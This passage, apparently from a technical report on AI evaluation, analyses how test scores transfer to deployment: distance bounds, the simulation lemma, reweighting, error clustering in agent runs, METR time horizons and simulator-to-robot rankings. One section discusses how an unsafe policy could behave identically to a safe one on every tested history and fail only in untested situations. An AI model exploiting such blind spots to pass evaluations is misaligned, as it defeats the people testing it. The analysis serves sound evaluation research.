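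The queries come from ordinary use. Kaur points out that a red-team benchmark may be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing how close it is to real attacks would require a large collection of them, and Kaur knows of no public one.

The scores also treat each prompt separately, so they cannot show whether a test reproduces the order of requests in a conversation. They also don't measure how much the model's behaviour changes between the two sets. A model may respond the same way to prompts with very different wording, and a small change to a prompt may change its response.

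### Bounding the change in score

For single cases, there is a simple bound:

|score on the test − score in deployment| ≤ total variation distance × range of scores.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If 10% of test cases and 30% of deployment cases are hard, the distance is 0.2. If an agent solves 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, its expected scores differ by 45 points, so its average can change by at most 0.2 × 45 = 9 points. Here it falls by the full 9 points, from 90.5% to 81.5%. An evaluator who knew only that scores lie between 0 and 1 would have to allow for a change of up to 20 points.

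Unlike the bound by Sun and colleagues, this one doesn't need a scale of difficulty, but it doesn't account for how similar two situations are. If every deployment question differs slightly from every test question, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

The bound doubles for a ranking, because one agent's lead over another on a single case can range from −1 to 1. An agent that leads on the test by more than twice the total variation distance also leads in deployment. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses total variation in a similar way for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. It adds up the guaranteed gains from each accepted change and subtracts the cumulative drift in users' tasks.

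The simulation lemma starts from the distance between the two environments at each step. An evaluator could in principle apply the single-case bound to whole episodes, but the distance measured over long episodes is often close to 1 even when the environments differ only slightly at each step.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose the same policy runs in the evaluation and deployment environments, and the rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, in every state, the probabilities of the next state under this policy differ between the environments by at most d in total variation distance. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, so the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

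Write V(s) for the expected total from state s in deployment and V̂(s) for the same quantity in the evaluation. Each total is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected total from the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s) V(s')  
V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s'|s) V̂(s').

Subtracting the second line from the first, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P(s'|s) V̂(s'), gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s'|s) − P̂(s'|s)] V̂(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s) [V(s') − V̂(s')].

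The first sum is the effect of one wrong step. By the single-case bound, it is at most d times the range of V̂, and so at most d/(1 − γ). The second sum is at most Δ, the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. Therefore

Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, and a 1% error at each of those steps can affect about 100 later ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of this horizon, while reward errors matter much less. An error of 0.01 in every reward would change the total by at most 1.

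Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual derivation overstates how errors build up, because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. They track the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. If each step preserves at least 99% of the overlap, at least 0.99^t of it remains after t steps. This gives

Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)),

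or about 49.7 in the example.

No better bound is possible from γ and d alone. Suppose an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step in one environment, but in the other has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that gives 0 forever. Its discounted total is 100 in the first and 50.3 in the second, so a one-step difference of 1% can nearly halve the score. The possible difference is much smaller in short episodes. Without discounting, Lobel and Parr's bound for the same d is 0.44 out of 10 after 10 steps and 36.6 out of 100 after 100 steps.

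*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress must come from training simulators differently, because the analysis can't be tightened further. But an evaluator who knows more about the process than γ and d can get a much tighter bound than the general one.

If the chance of a hard step in the two-state process is 0.01 higher in deployment after either kind of step, the share of hard steps rises from 10% to 13%. For the agent that solves 95% of easy steps and 50% of hard ones, the discounted total falls by only about 1.3 out of 100. Hard spells end quickly, so starting in the hard state instead of the easy one lowers the discounted total by only 1.32. If the evaluator uses 1.32 as the range in the derivation instead of 100, the bound becomes 0.99 × 0.01 × 1.32/0.01 ≈ 1.3, which matches the actual change. She can compute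 this range in her own simulator, without knowing V.

The same one-step distance d can therefore be harmless in a process that recovers from failures and serious in one where a failure is permanent. In either case, the evaluator has to show that d is small, which takes about 360,000 steps for a margin of 0.01, by the earlier calculation.

The distance also has to be small in every state that the agent might reach. A simulator learned from logs is usually most accurate in the states the logged agent visited most. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma that averages the simulator's error over the logged agent's behaviour. This version adds a term for how much the tested policy differs from that behaviour, so the guarantee is weaker when the difference is large.

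### Reweighting test results

An evaluator can also try to remove the error by weighting each test case by its density ratio, which is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. In the earlier example where model A led on the test and model B led in deployment, hard questions made up 10% of the test and 50% of the questions in deployment. Each hard question therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each easy one gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted scores are 67.5% for A and 75% for B, the same as their scores in deployment.

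Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because most of the information comes from a few hard questions. The effective sample size is usually approximated as the number of cases divided by their average squared weight, so the 1,000 questions here give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

For an agent with memory, the evaluator has to weight whole sequences, and the weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose she tests on independent steps but wants to know how the agent would perform in the two-state process. A hard step after a hard one is seven times as likely in deployment (0.7 against 0.1), so a sequence of four hard steps has a weight of 7³ = 343. The weights soon become too uneven to use:

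| Transitions per sequence | What 1,000 test sequences are worth |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 692 |
| 2 | 286 |
| 3 | 75 |
| 5 | 3 |

With ten transitions, she would need more than 800,000 test sequences to get as much information as one deployment sequence provides. Long runs of hard steps carry almost all the weight, and a test of ordinary size contains none of them.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study a related problem, in which the environment stays the same but the data come from a different policy. The ratios then compare the two policies' action probabilities, and their product grows unstable in the same way. Under the Markov property, however, the reward at a step depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. One can therefore replace the product with a single ratio: how often the new policy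 reaches this state and action at step t, divided by how often the old policy does.

If the environment also doesn't change over time and the agent keeps returning to the same states, the same ratio of long-run frequencies works for every step. With N episodes of T steps each, the lowest possible mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/(NT), and even one long episode can be enough. Without this stability over time, the error shrinks only as 1/N, and it may not shrink at all if the policies differ too much. Kallus and Uehara's estimator combines the ratios with a prediction of future rewards, and it converges to the right answer if either the ratios or the prediction does.

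Ratios of this kind can also correct the test that ranked the greedy agent above the careful one. A third of the greedy agent's steps in deployment are hard, compared with 10% of the test cases, so its hard test cases get a weight of 3.33 and its easy ones 0.74. Its score falls from 0.90 to 0.67. The careful agent meets no hard steps in deployment, so its hard test cases get a weight of 0 and its easy ones 1.11, and its score rises from 0.81 to 0.90. To calculate each agent's weights, the evaluator needs to know how the deployment environment responds to that agent's actions.

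A small sample from deployment may be enough for this. Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, estimate how much likelier each transition is in the real environment than in a simulator. They first train a neural network g to make

(average of ln g over deployment samples) − (average of g over simulator samples)

as large as possible. The best g is the density ratio. They do this once for triples of state, action and next state, and once for pairs of state and action, then divide the first ratio by the second. In the transition table at the start of this section, which has no actions, hard-to-hard pairs are seven times as common in deployment and hard steps are equally common, so the transition ratio is 7/1 = 7.

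The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the amount of data, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Katdare and colleagues then multiply the ratios along simulated trajectories, which again makes the error bound grow exponentially with the number of steps, and they limit the horizon to about 100 steps.

They tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm, which a simple controller moved to five target positions. The average return was −0.911 on the robot and −1.181 in the simulator, an error of about 30%. The correction brought the estimate to −1.095, an error of about 20%. Removing about a third of the gap is useful, but not enough to rely on the corrected score. The result also comes from only one controller on one arm. *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation* (Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) later combined simulator and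 real data. Like Kallus and Uehara, it used ratios of how often states occur instead of products of per-step ratios.

Replacing products with such ratios works only if the recorded state is complete. In the tiger game, an evaluator who treats the last sound as the state can estimate every one-step ratio perfectly and still undervalue the patient agent, because the weights leave out the information from earlier sounds.

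### Situations that the test never reaches

Reweighting requires every situation that can occur in deployment to have some chance of occurring in the evaluation, which is called a support condition. If a situation occurs in deployment but never in the evaluation, its density ratio has a zero in the denominator, and there is no evaluation result to reweight.

Comparing records from evaluation and deployment can miss a difference between them. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory* (2017) points out that two chains may be identical on a set of states that a record never leaves, so the record cannot show that they differ elsewhere, no matter how long it is.

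It may still be possible to bound the agent's average score in deployment when some situations are untested. If a share u of deployment cases is untested and the agent solves a share q of the rest, its average score lies between (1 − u)q and (1 − u)q + u. With u = 2%, this range is two percentage points wide. But the bound cannot support a claim that the agent fails less than once in a thousand cases, because the agent might fail in all of the untested 2%.

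When the agent doesn't influence which situations arise, the evaluator can estimate u, the share of deployment situations outside the range of the test, from a deployment log without running the agent. If none of 30,000 independent situations in the log falls outside that range, u is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This works only if she can recognise untested situations in the log.

### What can behaviour alone certify?

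*Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, ICML 2026) turns the support condition into an impossibility result. A fixed evaluator observes transcripts of an agent and must decide whether the agent's risk in deployment is below some limit. Suppose deployment includes a set B of histories that the evaluator never reaches, and the possible policies include some that differ only on B. Then there can be a safe policy and an unsafe one that behave identically on every history the evaluator can reach, with the unsafe one failing on B. Both produce transcripts with the same distribution, so more testing of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

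If each evaluation episode has a small probability ε of reaching B, detection is possible but takes on the order of 1/ε episodes. The two policies behave identically until an episode reaches B, so a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the probability of reaching B at least once. For 80% detection with 5% false alarms, that probability must be at least 75%, which takes about 1.39/ε episodes, or about 13,900 when ε = 1/10,000.

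Kaur gets figures of the same order of magnitude for benchmarks. If 1 in 10,000 prompts elicits a harmful answer, an evaluator needs 29,956 independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts elicits one, that shows only that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. The true limit is higher if many prompts share a template. With families of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts give only about as much information as 274 independent ones.

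The evaluator can reduce the number of episodes by seeking out the rare situations, because ε in the lower bound is the probability that the test reaches B, which can be much higher than the probability in deployment. In Kaur's made-up example, a red-team campaign elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as clean answers to about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence either way.

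Liu's result matters in practice only as far as its assumptions hold. The most debatable one is that policies can vary freely outside the test. If a controller always brakes when an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and it responds the same way at two metres and at three, then it must respond that way at every distance in between. Tests of a large neural network provide no such guarantee. Still, the theorem proves only that an unsafe policy that behaves identically in the test is possible. It does not show how likely training is to produce one.

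The twin doesn't need to be deceptive. For example, one controller for the weather station might save power on the second cloudy day, while another doesn't. If every test lasts one day and starts with a full battery, the two produce identical records, but only the controller that saves power keeps running through the third cloudy day.

B also has to be common enough in deployment to matter. If the risk elsewhere is zero and deployment reaches B less often than the limit allows, the agent satisfies the limit even if it fails on B every time. An evaluator can sometimes establish from a log, as above, whether B is this rare. The result covers only evidence from behaviour, whereas an engineer who reads the battery's specifications can predict the shutdown without waiting for three cloudy days.

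Liu calls an assumption that connects tested histories to untested ones a bridge assumption. Evaluators of an agent with memory almost always need one, because a long conversation or working session in deployment rarely repeats one from the test word for word. One example is the assumption that the agent acts only on its current observation. If that is true, an untested history poses no new problem as long as the evaluator has tested its latest observation.

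*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes certificates that list such assumptions along with a lower bound on reliability and the certificate's scope. The scope includes the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the system's parts are connected. If any part of the scope changes, the certificate no longer applies.

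## Are an AI agent's own errors independent from step to step?

An agent's mistake at one step can also make mistakes at later steps more or less likely. People who extrapolate from short tests to long use often assume instead that each step is right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that all N steps are right is then p^N. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would get through 100 steps without an error 36.6% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

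In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of this rule, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (a constant hazard), where the minutes are those a human expert would need. Its success rate on tasks of length t is then

2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life. With a half-life of one hour, it completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

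This extrapolation can be wrong if one error makes the next more likely, or if agents can repair their errors and still finish the task.

### How often one error follows another

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 565 runs on software-engineering tasks and 1,851 runs in which agents operated a computer through a terminal. The runs came from several families of models and averaged about 30 steps. Every step has a label, and a step counts as wrong if it is a decision that changes something, was a mistake given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

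| | Software engineering | Computer use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next step wrong after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Implied share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The last row is the long-run share of wrong steps in a first-order Markov chain with these probabilities. For software engineering, it is 0.030/(0.030 + 0.596).

If an evaluator knew only that 4.8% of steps are wrong and assumed that errors are independent, she would predict that 25% of 28-step runs contain no error. In the Markov chain, 42% of runs contain no error, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs.

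Some of the clustering may come from the labelling, since an annotator who has just marked one step as wrong may be more likely to mark the next one wrong too. But this seems unlikely to account for a difference of more than tenfold.

### Carry-over or harder tasks?

The table pools all tasks and models, which can create clustering without any carry-over, as it did with the two groups of users earlier. The software-engineering column would look the same if errors occurred independently of each other in 40.4% of the steps in 12% of runs, and the other 88% of runs had no errors. Such an extreme split is implausible, but milder differences in difficulty probably explain part of the clustering. Rahman and colleagues do not adjust these figures for difficulty.

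*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares tool calls within the same run to remove differences between tasks. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. For each task, Lee lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any tool not on the list is "off-canonical".

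Lee used only the cases in which a model succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others, which gave 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls. Within a run, an off-canonical call raised the chance that the next call was also off-canonical by 22.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 25.2). Differences between tasks or models cannot produce this result, because each run is its own baseline. The method is also biased slightly downward. With about 24 pairs per run, independent calls would give an estimate of roughly −4 points, because each off-canonical call leaves fewer of the run's total among its other calls.

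However, an off-canonical call may be sensible, as when an agent reads three files in a row with an unusual tool and so makes three such calls. The effect was nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), so a large part of it may come from agents continuing to work in the same way. Difficulty can also vary within a run. If one part of a task involves a badly documented program, several steps there may go wrong even if no error causes the next.

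Separating these explanations requires examining the errors themselves. Rahman and colleagues had a language model read each run and judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. It classed 42% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as consequences, and 61% in the last third. A second model agreed with these classifications only moderately well (Cohen's κ = 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The first model may also have overcounted consequences, since readers who look for causes tend to find them. Still, these results and Lee's comparison within runs make it likely that at least some of the clustering comes from earlier mistakes causing later ones.

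### Do correlated errors make long tasks harder?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a positive correlation ρ between an agent's errors makes failure on a task of T steps exponentially more likely than if the errors were independent, by a factor of order e^(ρT). It concludes that reducing the correlation should take priority over reducing the error rate.

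A two-step example shows that this can't be right in general. Suppose each step is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are right with probability 0.9² = 81%. If the errors are positively correlated, so that both steps are wrong 2% of the time instead of 1%, the probability that both are right rises to 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 82%. This exceeds the upper bound of 81.1% that Khanal and colleagues derive for this case.

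Their derivation starts from the fact that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors. But if the average number of errors stays the same, a larger variance usually means more runs with no errors as well as more runs with many.

Over 100 steps, the effect of clustering depends on which error rate stays fixed:

| Errors | Wrong steps overall | Chance of 100 right steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
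| Independent, 1% | 1% | 0.366 |
| Clustered, with the overall rate fixed at 1% | 1% | 0.542 |
| Clustered, with the rate after a right step fixed at 1% | 1.6% | 0.366 |

In both clustered cases, an error follows an error 40% of the time. If the overall error rate is fixed, the error rate after a correct step must be only 0.6%, so the first error tends to come later. If the error rate after a correct step is fixed instead, clustering doesn't affect when the first error occurs, because no error precedes it. It only adds later errors and makes it harder for the agent to recover.

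The design of a test determines which error rate an evaluator measures, though she may not notice. If she counts wrong steps in complete runs, she measures the overall rate, and p^N underestimates how many runs will be free of errors. If she tests single steps, each from a clean starting point, she measures the rate after a right step. She then predicts the number of error-free runs correctly but underestimates how many errors an agent makes in use, because her test never includes situations the agent has already damaged. For the computer-use agents, she would find 5.3% of steps wrong instead of about 11%.

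Khanal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. They treat a long task as four short ones, so if errors were independent, the model should have solved 0.758⁴ = 33% of the long tasks, but it solved only 22.2%. DeepSeek V3 solved 92.9% of the short tasks, which by the same calculation predicts 74.5% on the long ones, but it solved 84.8%.

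The factor of four is also a judgement. Short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and long ones take 30 to 120, so a factor based on human time would be much larger. Both models would then have done far better than predicted. Averaged over all ten models, the success rate was about the same on tasks of over two hours (52.1%) as on those of 30 to 120 minutes (50.5%). We can't tell from these results whether errors are correlated, because nobody measured errors at individual steps and the longer tasks may be harder or easier per step.

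### Recovery after a mistake

Under the rule p^N, every error is fatal. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of those that contained a mistake. The figure was 72% for software engineering and 19% for computer use. They describe these recovery rates as directional because the samples are smaller.

Differences in recovery rate can matter more than the clustering of errors. An agent with a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without an error succeeds 82% of the time if it recovers from 72% of the runs that go wrong (0.366 + 0.634 × 0.72), but only 49% of the time if it recovers from 19%.

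The software agents failed to notice their mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often revealed it. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but got less useful feedback from the environment and stayed stuck. The recovery rate therefore depends partly on the environment. If a coding benchmark has good tests and the code in deployment has none, the agent will probably recover less often in deployment, even if it makes its first mistake equally often.

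Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked more closely at how recovery fails. They examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together, and traced each failure back to its earliest cause:

- The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run.
- In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure. An agent acted on this evidence in only 7 of them.
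- Someone or something flagged a problem in 29 runs. In 34 runs there was some response, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none completely removed the effects of the fault.

When the agent made a new plan, it typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

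We can't estimate how often agents recover from this sample, because it contains only failures. A run in which the agents fully repaired the damage would usually have succeeded and been left out, so it is not surprising that no response fully worked. The annotator was a language model, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its judgements against a second human reading. They did compare its results with earlier human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the two locations were within one step of each other 59% of the time.

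The early faults are hard to explain with a constant hazard. If each step had the same small chance of starting a failure, the first fault in a failed run would come about halfway through on average. For the median to be 18% of the way through, the chance would have to be so high that only about 2% of runs had no fault. The start of a task may be riskier than later steps. In 13 of the runs, the fault was present before work began, mostly because a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task. But a fault can also lengthen the run, for instance when an agent waits 80 turns for a reply that will never come, and this makes the fault look early relative to the run's length.

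Lee, by contrast, concludes from tool calls that agents drift into failure gradually and that no single early mistake decides the outcome. Successful and failed attempts at the same task kept about equally close to the canonical tools for the first half of the run, and the difference became clear only near the end. Lee's conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent can use all the right tools while acting on a false belief. The late difference may also be an effect of failing, since a stuck agent will try other tools. Gradual drift and single decisive mistakes probably both occur, since Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs.

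### Fitting a Markov chain to an agent's steps

An absorbing Markov chain can represent recovery directly. It has working states, between which the agent moves, and two final states, success and failure, which it never leaves. Suppose an agent that is on track finishes the task with probability 8% at each step, goes off track with probability 3% and otherwise continues. Once off track, it gets back with probability 5%, fails for good with probability 10% and otherwise stays off track. If s is the chance of eventual success from on track and u from off track, then

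s = 0.08 + 0.89s + 0.03u  
u = 0.05s + 0.85u,

which gives s = 80% and u = 27%. If the chance of getting back rises from 5% to 20% per step, s rises to 89%, although the agent goes off track just as often.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes software that builds such a chain from records of an agent's steps. It groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "call a tool" and "retry", counts the transitions between them, and calculates the chance of success within a given number of steps. To check the chain, it uses AIC to compare order 1 with order 2, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare how long successful runs take in the model and in the data.

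On 15 sets of simulated runs from a process of order 2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accepted the order-1 chain every time, and AIC rejected it every time. A model can therefore reproduce how long tasks take and still be wrong about how many earlier steps affect the next one. On 30 sets from a process of order 1, the two checks together accepted the chain every time. On another seven sets of simulated runs, the predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of those in held-out runs.

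All of these runs came from Markov chains that the researchers built, so the results show that the software works when its assumptions hold. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges that the results don't show that real agents have order 1. Logs of real agents also mix easy and hard tasks, which can make AIC select a higher order even if each task on its own has order 1.

There is good reason to doubt that a first-order Markov chain of right and wrong steps can predict whether a run succeeds. In 84.1% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step was right when judged by itself. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file and then takes ten sensible steps, the tenth step gets the same label as it would if the file still existed. In the chain, a streak of errors in software engineering lasts 1.7 steps on average, but the damage can last until the end of the run. A useful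 chain therefore has to include the condition of the task in its states.

### Checking the half-life against METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives agents tasks and measures each task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

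If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, h, because setting 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1.25) = 0.32h. On METR's original set of tasks, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. The half-life model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

The 50% horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But even if it were at the lower end, the 80% horizon of 27 minutes would be only a quarter of it. The 80% horizon is also uncertain, so one model's ratio isn't conclusive, but it is far below 0.32.

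A mix of easy and hard tasks could explain this even if every task has a constant hazard. Suppose that, at every length, the model has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of the tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. (These figures are invented to fit the two horizons.)

| Task length | Success with one half-life (4 h 49 min) | Success with the mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
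| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 24% |

The hard tasks cause nearly all the failures at short lengths, which pulls the 80% horizon down. By 4 hours 49 minutes, the model fails almost all the hard tasks, and the easy ones keep the average at 50%. Extrapolating from the 50% horizon with a single half-life would therefore underestimate failures on short tasks and overestimate them on long ones. At one minute, the failure rate would be about 1%, not the 0.2% predicted by a single half-life, which matters a great deal for a claim that failures stay below a limit.

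Khanal and colleagues note that a document-processing task of 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length takes 15 to 25. The average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 on their shortest tasks to 0.44 on their longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A half-life measured in human minutes is therefore very unlikely to be the same for both kinds of task.

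Repeated attempts also show that difficulty varies. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if tasks differ in difficulty, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts is higher than the average success rate to the power k. In Lee's data, about 24% of attempts succeeded. If every model had had that chance on every task, about 30 of the 2,286 model-task pairs would have succeeded on all three attempts, but 286 did.

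Part of that excess comes from differences between the 22 models, and part from differences in task length, which are compatible with a constant hazard. A better test would run a single model repeatedly on tasks of similar length. If the model nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others, the tasks differ in difficulty. If it succeeds about equally often on all of them, the low ratio must have another cause, such as a high risk of failure at the start of every task.

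In January 2026, METR moved to a revised set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later models have reached 50% horizons of about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) and at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview). METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. These horizons can't be compared with the 27 minutes above, because a ratio is meaningful only if both horizons come from the same model, tasks and fitted curve.

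## Can a test environment unlike deployment still rank agents correctly?

A test can get every score wrong and still put agents in the right order. Two agents swap places only if the test favours the weaker one by more than the real gap between them. So a developer who only wants to pick the best of several agents can use a fairly crude test environment, if its errors are similar for all of them.

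Robotics is a good field for checking this because researchers can run the same controller in a simulator and on a real robot.

### Measuring agreement

Studies of simulators usually report the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates. If policy i succeeds at rate S_i in the simulator and R_i in reality, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ (S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √[Σ (S_i − S̄)² × Σ (R_i − R̄)²].

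The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It stays the same if every score is 20 points lower in the simulator, or half as high, so a high correlation is no evidence that the scores themselves transfer. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks.

SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tests published in 2024, introduced a measure of how costly the ranking mistakes are, called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the real gap between them, and otherwise it is zero. One takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these over all policies:

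| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The simulator reverses the order of A and B, whose real performance differs by 0.20, and ranks C correctly. The MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3 = 0.133. The Pearson correlation is high, at 0.87, but a developer who trusted this simulator would choose B and lose 20 points of real performance.

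A low MMRV can also mean that the policies barely differ. If A's real success rate were 0.61, the same swap would give an MMRV of only 0.007.

### Simulators against real robots

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm. It tests five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on nine tabletop tasks. The tests cover four kinds of change: the look of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, and objects the policy had not seen before. The paper reports 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The table averages results over the kinds of change that each simulator supports, which for SIMPLER excludes unseen objects.

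| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The top scorer in both REALM and VLA-Arena is also the best policy on the real robot under three of the four kinds of change, although REALM looks clearly better here. The same policy scores highest in REALM under all four, and it happens to win on the real robot under three of them.

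The real ranking is also uncertain because it comes from 45 real trials per policy for each kind of change. With that many trials, a difference between two policies that succeed about half the time is significant only if it is at least about 21 percentage points. Some disagreements between the simulated and real rankings may therefore be errors in the real one. With five policies, a simulator that ordered them at random would also reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

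The three simulators also differ in which changes hurt the policies most. In REALM, as on the real robot, unseen objects hurt them most and a new layout came second. In VLA-Arena, a new layout hurt them most by far. The paper concludes that policies should fail in a good simulator the same way they fail in reality. This is plausible, but three simulators are too few to establish a relationship between failure patterns and rankings.

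An evaluator can improve the ranking without changing the simulator. When the researchers briefly trained the policies on demonstrations recorded in REALM, the average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875 and the MMRV halved. A policy trained mostly on real images may do badly in a simulator because the images look unfamiliar, and a little training on simulated ones fixes this. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator reproduced the real pattern of failures less well than with none, probably because the policies had become too specialised. The researchers needed the real results to find the best number, so it may differ for other policies.

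*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-built simulator with a video-generating model. The policy chooses an action from a generated image, and the video model generates the next image from that action and the previous images, so mistakes in the video can build up over a trial. Each trial started from the first images of a real one in RoboArena, a benchmark on physical robots, and GPT-4o scored the policy's progress from 0 to 5. Over eight policies and 4,186 generated trials, the Pearson correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989 and the rank correlation was 0.970.

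These figures are impressive for a system that needs no robot, but they come from its own developers. Because the GPT-4o scores are on a different scale from the leaderboard, the figures support a claim about ranking but not about scores. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between results in a video model and results on real robots, across several tasks and several stages of each policy's training.

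### What does a correlation of 0.99 prove?

A correlation of 0.989 across eight policies is unlikely to be due to chance. The usual approximation, which treats the policies as a random sample, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 0.998. For a correlation of 0.79 across five policies, the interval is about −0.3 to 0.99, which includes zero.

The bigger problem is that the correlation between simulated and real success rates depends on how far apart the policies are. Suppose a simulator's score for each policy is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation will be about 0.99. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, it will be about 0.71. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, with about a 24% chance of misordering two policies whose real success rates differ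 by 5 points.

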